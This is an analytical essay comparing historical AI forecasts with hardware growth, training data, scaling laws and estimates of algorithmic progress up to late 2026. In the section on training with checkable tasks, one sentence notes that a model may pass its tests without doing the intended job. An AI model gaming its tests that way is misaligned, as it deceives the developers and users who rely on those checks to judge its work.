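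The supercomputer dates also depend on the precision used. The Chinese machine LineShine does 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second on the standard test and 7.9 × 10^18 on a version that allows lower precision, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). If speeds double every twelve to eighteen months, that difference equals two or three years of progress. Lower precision is probably the fairer comparison, because Bostrom counted a single bit of nerve signal as an operation. By that standard, computers passed the thresholds somewhat earlier than the table shows, and the wait for general AI was longer.

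### What happened at the thresholds

In November 2005, eWeek reported a claim that Blue Gene/L, by then twice its earlier size, ran nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. The laboratory used it to help maintain the US nuclear stockpile. A few weeks earlier, Bostrom had added a note to his paper saying that the machine had passed Moravec's figure and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years. In March 2008, he again reported no major breakthrough.

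Computers had already passed some lower estimates. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, above Moravec's figure from the 1970s. Moravec mentions that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about six million dollars and measured more than 10^13. That reached the low end of Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate for human-level intelligence, on the kind of cluster he had in mind. In November 2026, when Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) appeared, the fastest listed machine ran at about 22,000 times Moravec's 1998 figure.

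Someone who thinks the brain's fine detail matters can still argue that hardware has not reached the threshold. Bostrom's 2005 note cites Blue Brain, a Swiss project whose very detailed simulation of nerve cells would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second for a whole brain. LineShine is about nine times too slow for that on the standard test. But the small-team model relied on low thresholds, because nobody in 2000 could have hoped to run a mind on a cluster of PCs if it needed 10^19 operations per second.

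This doesn't refute the idea that the hardware was good enough, because nobody tried to build a mind on Blue Gene/L. The better-known forecasters didn't think fast computers would become intelligent unaided either. Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". Under the small-team model, hardware only had to stop being an obstacle, and we can check whether it did by looking at a later design.

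### Running a mind and training one

GPT-3 is a neural network that OpenAI introduced in 2020. It learned from an enormous amount of text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. It could write essays, translate and answer questions, though often badly, and it was well short of general AI.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, producing one word takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, so producing ten words a second takes about 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Bostrom mentions an $85 million supercomputer, due in 2000, that would do 10^13 operations per second. Judged by arithmetic speed alone, that machine could have run GPT-3 faster than most people read. In that sense, those who said in 2000 that the hardware already existed had a point.

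Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on a well-known AI forecast. That many operations would have taken the supercomputer of 2000 more than three hundred years, and Blue Gene/L, at its mid-2005 speed, about 23 years. Summit could have done them in under ten days, and LineShine could do them in about thirteen hours.

So hardware was still a major obstacle in 2005 for the method that eventually worked. A team that had GPT-3's full design and training text that year could not have computed the 175 billion numbers that make the program useful.

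Moravec anticipated part of this. In the same 1998 paper, he wrote that big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would process large training sets, and that the makers would then copy the results into every robot. A thousand times 10^14 is 10^17, the speed Summit reached two years before GPT-3. Moravec also told Hanson that human intuition requires "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed.

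But he didn't adjust his predicted dates to reflect any of this, and it undermines his reason for waiting until computers cost $1,000. It would be wasteful to tie up an expensive supercomputer to make a single artificial person, but using it for a few weeks to make a program that anyone can copy a million times is a much better deal. AI companies eventually spent their money that way.

### A lifetime of thinking

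We can convert a brain's speed into an amount of training compute by counting the operations it performs while growing up. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, a thirty-year-old's brain has performed about 10^23 operations, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-3.

The match is striking, but GPT-3 could not do most of a thirty-year-old's work. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or two hundred of Moravec's lifetimes. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes growth in training compute of 3.6 times a year, which would put the largest training runs of 2026 at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or two thousand lifetimes. The essay, published in 2026, still describes general AI as not yet invented.

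Which AI model matches a human lifetime of computation depends on the brain estimate used. Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second gives a lifetime total of 10^25, which is close to GPT-4's training compute. Bostrom's 10^17 gives 10^26, close to the extrapolated figure for 2026. The estimates span a factor of a thousand, and AI training compute grew by that much in about six years, so some model was bound to come close to each of them. If general AI arrives soon, Bostrom's upper figure will look like a good prediction, even though he got it by multiplying four rounded guesses.

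The comparison also leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the brain a baby is born with, while a network like GPT-3 starts with random numbers. So some of the network's training has to do what evolution already did for the baby, though nobody knows how much.

### Would a better design need less?

Yudkowsky later rejected this whole way of forecasting when he criticized Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which turned several brain-based figures into dates. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he didn't trust the figures and expected a change of method to make the calculation irrelevant. The essay compares this to the aeroplane, which people couldn't build in 1900 but could in 1920.

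The objection's logic is sound. Evolution built the brain out of slow, living cells, and the speed of that one design doesn't show how much computing power a different design would need for the same job. The difference can be huge. By Moravec's own figures, a person doing sums manages less than one instruction per second, using a brain he rated at 10^14. A pocket calculator does sums far faster with almost no computing power.

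The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's own estimate from 2001, which he had reached by discounting a figure for the brain.

Some evidence suggests that the hardware requirement depends heavily on method. The essay quotes a threefold improvement each year in how much AI developers get from a given amount of computing. If that rate applied to GPT-3's level of ability, matching it in 2026 would take about a seven-hundredth of the original compute, and Blue Gene/L could do it in twelve days instead of 23 years. So the hardware of 2005 may have been enough for a GPT-3 if programmers had known then what people knew in 2026.

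That supports the small-team model more in principle than in practice. The better methods came gradually, over years when researchers also had much faster machines to test them on. The essay finds no change by 2026 as sweeping as the one Yudkowsky expected.

### Whose dates were closer?

AI progress became very fast after 2020, and by 2026 AI programs were finishing some tasks that take a person many hours. None of the predictions based on hardware has fully come true, but Moravec's 2020s, Kurzweil's 2029 and the end of Vinge's window in 2030 all fall in roughly the right period. The Singularity Institute's best guess was at least fifteen years too early.

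Bostrom predicted hardware well but software less well. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscience would have supplied the principles needed to build a mind modeled on the brain. Researchers instead made most of their progress with a descendant of the training method he had said doesn't scale well. In 2008 he clarified that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

The hardware forecasters were partly lucky. When hardware improves exponentially, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the forecast by only a few years. Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that a thousandfold error would delay AI by about eight years. In practice, supercomputers took thirteen years to get from Moravec's figure to Bostrom's upper one. Moravec also made two mistakes that had opposite effects. He left training out of his threshold, which made AI look too near, and he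 required a $1,000 machine, which made it look further away.

Earlier forecasts were less accurate. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. In 1974 Moravec thought an Apollo-scale effort could assemble enough computing power in about ten years.

Luck doesn't explain everything, though. A team can repeat a ten-day training run whenever it goes wrong, but nobody starts one that will take 23 years. Vinge expected something like this in 1993. He thought writing the software would involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so machines would have to become substantially more powerful than the brain before anyone succeeded.

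## What did data and scale contribute?

Training a network takes examples as well as a fast computer, and around 2000 researchers used very few examples. Language researchers usually trained and compared their programs on a million words or less, about ten novels' worth, although the web already held hundreds of billions. Banko and Brill (2001), who worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker, tried a thousand times more text in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. Before working on cleverer methods, they decided to see how much the existing ones would improve with more text.

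Banko and Brill trained four simple learning methods on up to a billion words to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Edited text supplies the answers, because the writer has nearly always picked the right word, so a program can hide the word, guess it and check. Accuracy rose by a roughly steady amount with each tenfold increase in text, and none of the four methods had levelled off at a billion words. For "among" and "between", accuracy rose from 82% after a million words to 90% after a billion. Letting several methods vote, a standard way to improve accuracy, helped with small collections but hurt with the largest.

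They also tested a program that learned from a million correct words, labelled the rest of the text itself, and kept only the cases where ten versions of it agreed. In choosing between "then" and "than", this raised accuracy from 96.2% to 97.2%, but accuracy fell to 95.9% as the program added more of its own labels. Training on a billion words of correct text gave 98.8%. The program had no source of correction beyond what it had already learned, a problem that recurs in much larger systems.

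In 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the case for data more generally in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They pointed out that the most successful language programs did speech recognition and translation, which are harder than many tasks that programs did badly. But people transcribe and translate every day, so there was a huge supply of worked examples. The article also describes a program that cuts an unwanted car out of a photograph and fills the hole with part of another picture. The program did poorly with thousands of photographs to choose from, but the same algorithm did quite well with millions.

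Halevy and his co-authors complained of "physics envy", as Yudkowsky had in 2002, but their answer was to have programs learn from the web, spelling mistakes included. They also noted the cost of writing knowledge down by hand, the approach Lenat's Cyc project took. Another project had spent $10,000 a page encoding part of a chemistry textbook. Their advice to count words and phrases rather than have programs invent abstract concepts has held up less well, since the neural networks that later overtook programs based on those counts do form concepts of their own.

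### ImageNet and AlexNet

Labelled pictures were much harder to get than edited sentences. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) presented 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, about a hundred times as many images as the usual labelled sets. They took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and searched for each one on image search engines. Only about a tenth of the results showed the right thing, so people had to check them.

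The team first estimated that one person checking two images a second without a break would need about 19 years. Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) recall in *Where have we been?* that they then considered having programs do part of the work. The objection was that a dataset made by machines can only match the best algorithms of its time. They eventually used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked images, with several voting on each one, and the collection grew to 15 million.

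From 2010 an annual contest used about 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The best entry in 2010 had an error rate of 28%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, and won with 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. They got 15.3% by averaging the predictions of several networks. A single network had an error rate of about 18%.

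AlexNet's first layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter is a grid of weights, the same at every position, that responds to one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. Training sets the filters, along with the rest of the 60 million parameters, by backpropagation, which Bostrom had said doesn't scale well. The basic design dated from the 1980s. The Toronto team added a simpler kind of unit that trained several times faster, and switched off random units during training so that the network couldn't rely on memorising. Even 1.2 million images were too few for a network that size, so the team also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies.

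Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost roughly $500 each. The team wrote that their experiments suggested faster cards and bigger datasets alone would improve the results.

AlexNet fits the small-team model as far as hardware goes, since three people in Toronto trained it on two gaming cards. The training run took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which the supercomputer Blue Gene/L could have done in about an hour in 2005. But ImageNet, the dataset the team used, didn't exist then, and it took 49,000 people to label. The team's techniques mattered too, so the delay wasn't entirely due to data, but for recognising images, labelled data looks like a tighter limit than computing power.

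By the end of the contest, the best error rate was about 3%, against 5.1% for a person who had practised the task. The networks had grown much deeper by then, but Gupta (2017) noted in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that the available datasets had not grown to match. The need to pay people to label pictures had become the main limit on their size.

### Scaling laws

Text avoids that bottleneck because nobody has to label it. When a network learns to predict the next word, its guesses can be checked against the text itself, as they were for Banko and Brill's programs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured how such predictions improve with scale. They used the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Their networks had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that only encode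 the vocabulary, and learned from up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

They scored each network by its loss. If a network gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so lower is better and a perfect prediction scores zero. They averaged this over a great deal of text that the network had not seen in training. When the data is ample and the network is the best size for the budget, the average loss L depends on the training compute C like this:

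L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here C is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

For a training run of one petaflop/s-day, the formula gives a loss of (3.1 × 10^8)^0.050, or about 2.66. With a thousand times the compute, it gives (3.1 × 10^5)^0.050, or about 1.88. At these losses, the network would typically give the right token about a 7% chance after the small run and 15% after the large one. The large run is 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the round figure of 10^23 for GPT-3. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 later that year, it found that the trend continued, with small deviations, over another hundredfold increase in compute.

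The returns diminish steeply. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3%, and doubling the parameters, with enough data, cuts it by about 5%. Halving the loss would take a million times the compute. Because text is partly unpredictable, the loss must flatten out somewhere, although Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of that in the range they tested. The formula predicts only the loss, not when a network will be able to write a working program.

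Kaplan and colleagues also studied network design, which bears more directly on the small-team model. They compared networks of similar size but very different shape, and one with six layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48. If a missing insight lay in the arrangement of the layers, the comparison might have revealed it. But it covered only variations on the Transformer, and an older kind of network did worse at using words from further back in the text.

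For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a network five times as large and only twice the data, even though their formulas show that doubling the data lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger network needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. In 2022 a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla found that this recommendation included too little data.

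Moravec and Kurzweil had extrapolated hardware trends and assumed that ability would follow. Now a company could estimate how much a larger training run would reduce the loss before paying for it.

### Compute and money

Companies paid for much larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates last updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that cheaper computing contributed only about 1.4-fold a year and larger budgets the rest. Epoch AI finds that compute for AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, also mostly because of higher spending.

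The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a billion times AlexNet's training compute and more than double the 2 × 10^26 FLOP that the slower growth rate in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* implied for 2026, so that extrapolation was too low.

Total investment in AI computing is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Much of this is spent on running models rather than training them, and most of the computing power is probably outside the leading labs.

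Researchers developed better methods over the same years, so compute doesn't explain all of the improvement. But nobody has built a leading language model without a very large training run.

### What people supplied

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on 20.3 million web documents, about 16 billion words. The documents were pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, in posts that had earned at least three points from other users. The training data therefore relied on people both to write the text and to judge which pages were worth reading.

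GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest option on a European Union form. At about four bytes per token, that is at least 40 terabytes, so Moravec's remark to Hanson about "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" was a good guess.

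Training on web text doesn't by itself make a network helpful. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and could follow a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI addressed this in a version called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and then ranked alternative answers from the model. A second network learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI trained the model by trial and error to score well on those predictions, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. A modest amount of human judgement had improved usefulness more than a hundredfold increase in size, though only in a network already trained on a great deal of text.

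Developers then began paying for expertise. OpenAI describes working with experienced professionals to create data that represents "real-world knowledge work". Developers also give their models practice tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. This method doesn't require written solutions, but a person or another model still has to create the tasks and the checks.

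This is very different from the early plans, which relied first on modules that programmers would write and then on a design that needed little human data. To quantify Yudkowsky's comparison with a baby, suppose a person hears or reads 30,000 words a day for thirty years, or about 330 million words. Ten trillion tokens is more than 20,000 times that.

That gap somewhat supports Byrnes's argument that the human brain proves a better design is possible. But the claim in 2000 was that a team could find such a design soon, and the teams that made the most progress did so by using more human data.

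### Learning Go without people

The best evidence for the early view is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after first learning from millions of positions in human games. AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a much stronger program that had also started from human games.

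AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its first choice is closer to what the search found, and its estimate is closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

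Human games may even have held the earlier program back. DeepMind trained a similar network to imitate experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

AlphaGo Zero closely matched the small-team model's prediction about data. It had an elegant design, used hardly any human knowledge, and reached superhuman play within days. But it doesn't support the claim about modest hardware, because DeepMind used large amounts of computation in place of human games. Outside estimates put the 40-day run at more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-3.

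Go makes that exchange possible because its rules are short and exact. A computer can play millions of games without touching the real world, the winner is always clear, and a program playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Search and the final score also provide a way to correct the program's current predictions, which Banko and Brill's self-labelling program lacked. Most work has none of these advantages. A business plan, for example, may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can run it a million times.

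Mathematics and programming fall in between. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without showing it any worked solutions in that stage. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. The "Zero" refers only to that stage, since DeepSeek started from a network that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, came closer to AlphaGo Zero. It searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but its practice problems were machine translations and variations of about a million problems written by people.

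So the method extends beyond games, and where a reliable checker exists, a model can surpass the examples people gave it. But a program may pass its tests without doing the job they were meant to measure. No one has yet used this method to produce a broadly capable system without first training it on human writing.

By late 2026 the strongest models combined all of these sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, describes advances in coding, office work, problem-solving, and reasoning about new mathematical and scientific questions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models by December. For the preceding model, Fable 5, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which AI models produce. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content*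 (2026) for a related model, Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and adds licensed material, printed works the company acquired, conversations from users who allowed it, and preference data for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's list for GPT-6 Astra is similar, and its synthetic data came partly from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an independent assessment, grades the GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 summaries D+ for usefulness. The companies' documents don't give the share of each kind of data, so an outsider can't work out how much of the models' ability came from human writing and how much from practice.

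## How much did new algorithms contribute?

Two networks can train on the same text with the same computing power and end up with very different abilities because one has a better design or training procedure. Researchers measure such improvements by how much computing power they save in training. If a new method reaches the same score as an old one with a tenth of the computing power, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

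The saving can change with the compute budget, so the gain is a function, f(C). The new method needs only C / f(C) compute to match the old one's result at compute C. If f(C) is 2 at every budget, the method halves the compute needed, both for a student with one graphics card and for a company with a data centre. If f(C) grows with C, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, and it helps the company much more.

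The small-team model requires large algorithmic gains at small budgets. A design that was a thousand times more efficient on any machine would let a few people with a $100,000 computer compete with a company spending $100 million.

### Matching AlexNet for less

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI rebuilt popular image-recognition networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives this rate as a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months.

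This result favours the small-team model. A good desktop computer of 2000, doing a billion FLOP per second, would have needed about 16 years to train AlexNet. With 2019 methods, it would have needed about four months, if it had enough memory and a set of labelled pictures.

The rate depends heavily on the level of performance chosen, though. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the same kind of measurement to several levels. The compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, near the best anyone had achieved, it halved every 20 days. Few networks reach the highest levels, so a single efficient new network can produce an implausibly fast trend.

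### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues wanted a single rate for language models. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that people had tested on Wikipedia articles or a standard set of news text, and started from a scaling law for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no network can remove. The other two terms are the errors from limited network size and limited data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each parameter and token becomes more effective over time. They multiplied N by e^(a·t) and D by e^(b·t), where t is the time since a reference year, and fitted a and b to the 231 results. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so compute efficiency improves by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

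By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The estimate is very uncertain. In the published version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 64-fold to 1.5-fold.

The central rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Later papers often give the same figure for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to physical compute, which grew about a millionfold over the same period.

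They also estimated how much two well-known changes reduced the compute needed for training. Switching to the Transformer reduced it about 7-fold, with an interval from 3-fold to 46-fold. Hernandez and Brown had found a 61-fold reduction when they compared a Transformer with an older translation network. The second change, DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla correction to the balance between network size and data, reduced compute 2-fold to 4-fold.

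If 22,000 is right, most of the gain must have come from something other than these two changes. It could have come from hundreds of small improvements, or from better training text, which the method can't separate from better algorithms.

Whitfill (2025) questioned the number in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The equation assumes that all labs in a given year have equally good methods, but some have better ones. A lab also decides how much to spend after seeing how its method does in small trials. If labs with the best methods use modest amounts of data, and weaker labs use enormous amounts to compensate, the records will contain excellent small models and mediocre large ones. Data will then seem to help less than it does, and the equation will overestimate how much of the improvement came with time. If the labs with the best methods also use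 the most data, the equation will underestimate it.

Some evidence hints that the first case is closer to the truth. The data exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the method fixed, but near 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so on a first pass Whitfill found the rate about nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce it from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. But the correction is so large that records of finished models probably can't settle the matter.

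### Taking a modern network apart

Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses both the method and the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and put older parts back one at a time, a technique called ablation.

Most of the individual changes saved little compute. A newer formula for each unit's output reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of marking word order by 1.44, moving the step that keeps numbers in a sensible range by 1.87, and a better rule for adjusting parameters by about 1.7. Changes to the schedule that shrinks those adjustments during training saved less than 5%.

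The gains also didn't multiply, though earlier work had assumed they would. If they had, four of these changes together would have made the Transformer about 3.5 times as efficient, but the Transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts weren't built for it, so the swap exaggerates how much better the modern engine is.

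They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the 1990s network design that was standard for language before it. An LSTM processes text one token at a time, carrying forward a summary of the earlier tokens. A Transformer can use any earlier token directly, up to a length limit. At the smallest scale, all the changes, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Other studies suggested that improvements left out of the ablations might add less than another 10-fold, which would put the total under 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

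The missing gain appeared when they trained Transformers and LSTMs at many sizes. They assumed that no network could get its loss below 1.9 on their web text. With ten times the compute, the part of the loss above 1.9 fell by about 19% for the Transformer and about 14% for the LSTM. So as compute grows, the LSTM needs a larger and larger multiple of the Transformer's compute to reach the same loss. A Transformer with the older parts improved almost as fast as the modern one, which suggests that the refinements since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

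The benefit of Chinchilla rebalancing also depends on scale, because the error it corrects grows with the compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger network. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla recommends about 20. Following that recommendation with the same compute would have meant roughly 50 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, and a trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, the correction reduces the compute needed by about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP and about 7-fold at 10^23.

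They then combined the pieces for the largest language models of 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP on their trend line. In the latest version of the paper, the total gain over an LSTM is 3,360-fold. The Transformer accounts for 352-fold and Chinchilla rebalancing for 3.7-fold, which leaves about 2.6-fold for everything else. Because gains multiply, it is fair to divide them by their logarithms, which puts the two changes at 88% of the total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the remaining 2.6-fold, or about 9% a year over eleven years, as the part that doesn't depend on scale.

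Many articles quote a total of about 20,000-fold from an earlier version of the paper. That figure was for the larger budgets of 2025. The earlier version's total for 2023 was 6,930-fold, and the new total is about half of that. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times the new total. Better data may explain some of this gap, since Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on the effect of data.

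### From a small budget to a large one

Two results from the earlier version show both why scale matters so much and how uncertain the large numbers are. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These budgets are the Transformer's, so we can write the gain as g(T), meaning that an LSTM needs g(T) × T to match a Transformer trained with T. If the gain follows a power law, its exponent is

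b = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln(3 × 10^16 / 10^15) ≈ 0.417

and the gain is

g(T) = 6.3 × (T / 10^15)^0.417

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the gain about 2.6-fold.

In 2000, a small team with one good PC could do about 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP in a month. That lies between the two results, and the formula gives a gain of about 9. The gain would have been well worth having, but the team could have got roughly the same by buying eight more PCs. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, about the size of GPT-3's, the formula gives a gain of about 14,000. An LSTM would then need 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP to match the Transformer, nearly three times as much as the largest training run that Epoch AI lists.

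Extended to smaller scales, the formula implies that the two networks perform equally well at about 10^13 FLOP, or three hours on that PC. Someone who tried both designs for an afternoon in 2000 might have seen no difference. Ho and colleagues likewise note that older designs can be more efficient than the Transformer at small scales.

But the large number is extrapolated far beyond the tested budgets. A budget of 10^23 FLOP is more than three million times the larger of the two, which are only a factor of 30 apart. If the second gain had been 20 instead of 26, the formula would give about 3,300 at 10^23 FLOP, and if it had been 33, about 49,000. The paper's latest version revises the two gains to 7.9 and 29, which gives about 9,000.

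The second result also relies on extrapolating the LSTM trend beyond the data. An LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP (26 × 3 × 10^16) to match that Transformer, but Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total depends on the difference between the two slopes. They kept the results at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed that difference by a quarter in either direction. The total then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the Transformer and Chinchilla always made up most of it. They also admit that tuning LSTMs as carefully as people have tuned Transformers might narrow the gap. But they used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably favors the LSTM, because it is weak at using words from further back.

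Other evidence is mixed. An earlier study of speech recognition also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Another study compared several designs, including a mixture of the two, and found little difference. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure to me, but the estimate of its size at 10^23 FLOP could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Progress without new ideas

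If the effect is real, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. For example, if everyone switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, invented nothing more, and bought more computers each year, their methods would seem to improve every year relative to an LSTM, because the advantage of that one switch would keep growing. The same methods would show no improvement relative to a 2018 Transformer.

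Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates this using figures from the earlier version of the paper. The methods gain 21,400-fold over an LSTM if compute rises as it did between 2017 and 2025, but only 155-fold if compute is held at 10^18 FLOP, and most of that smaller gain still comes from the Transformer. Forethought adds that the real contrast may be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with a twofold gain at every scale, while two other studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that kept growing with compute.

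### How fast are methods improving now?

Estimates for recent years differ even more, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012 to 2023, including better data | About 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text at the largest budgets, 2012 to 2023 | About 2.1-fold |
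| Patel and Han | Small models on fairly easy tests, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Byrnes | Core learning methods since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla | At most about 1.3-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including better data | About 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures. For each of a series of ability levels, Scher, a researcher at MIRI, found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then used the slope of a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed for that level fell. The typical slope was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Scher's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

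Lines like these often rest on very few models, so they can mislead. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million. It's more likely that xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute for the result it got.

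Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI mentions an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Efficiency estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so a team can look thirty times as efficient only because someone else has already trained that model.

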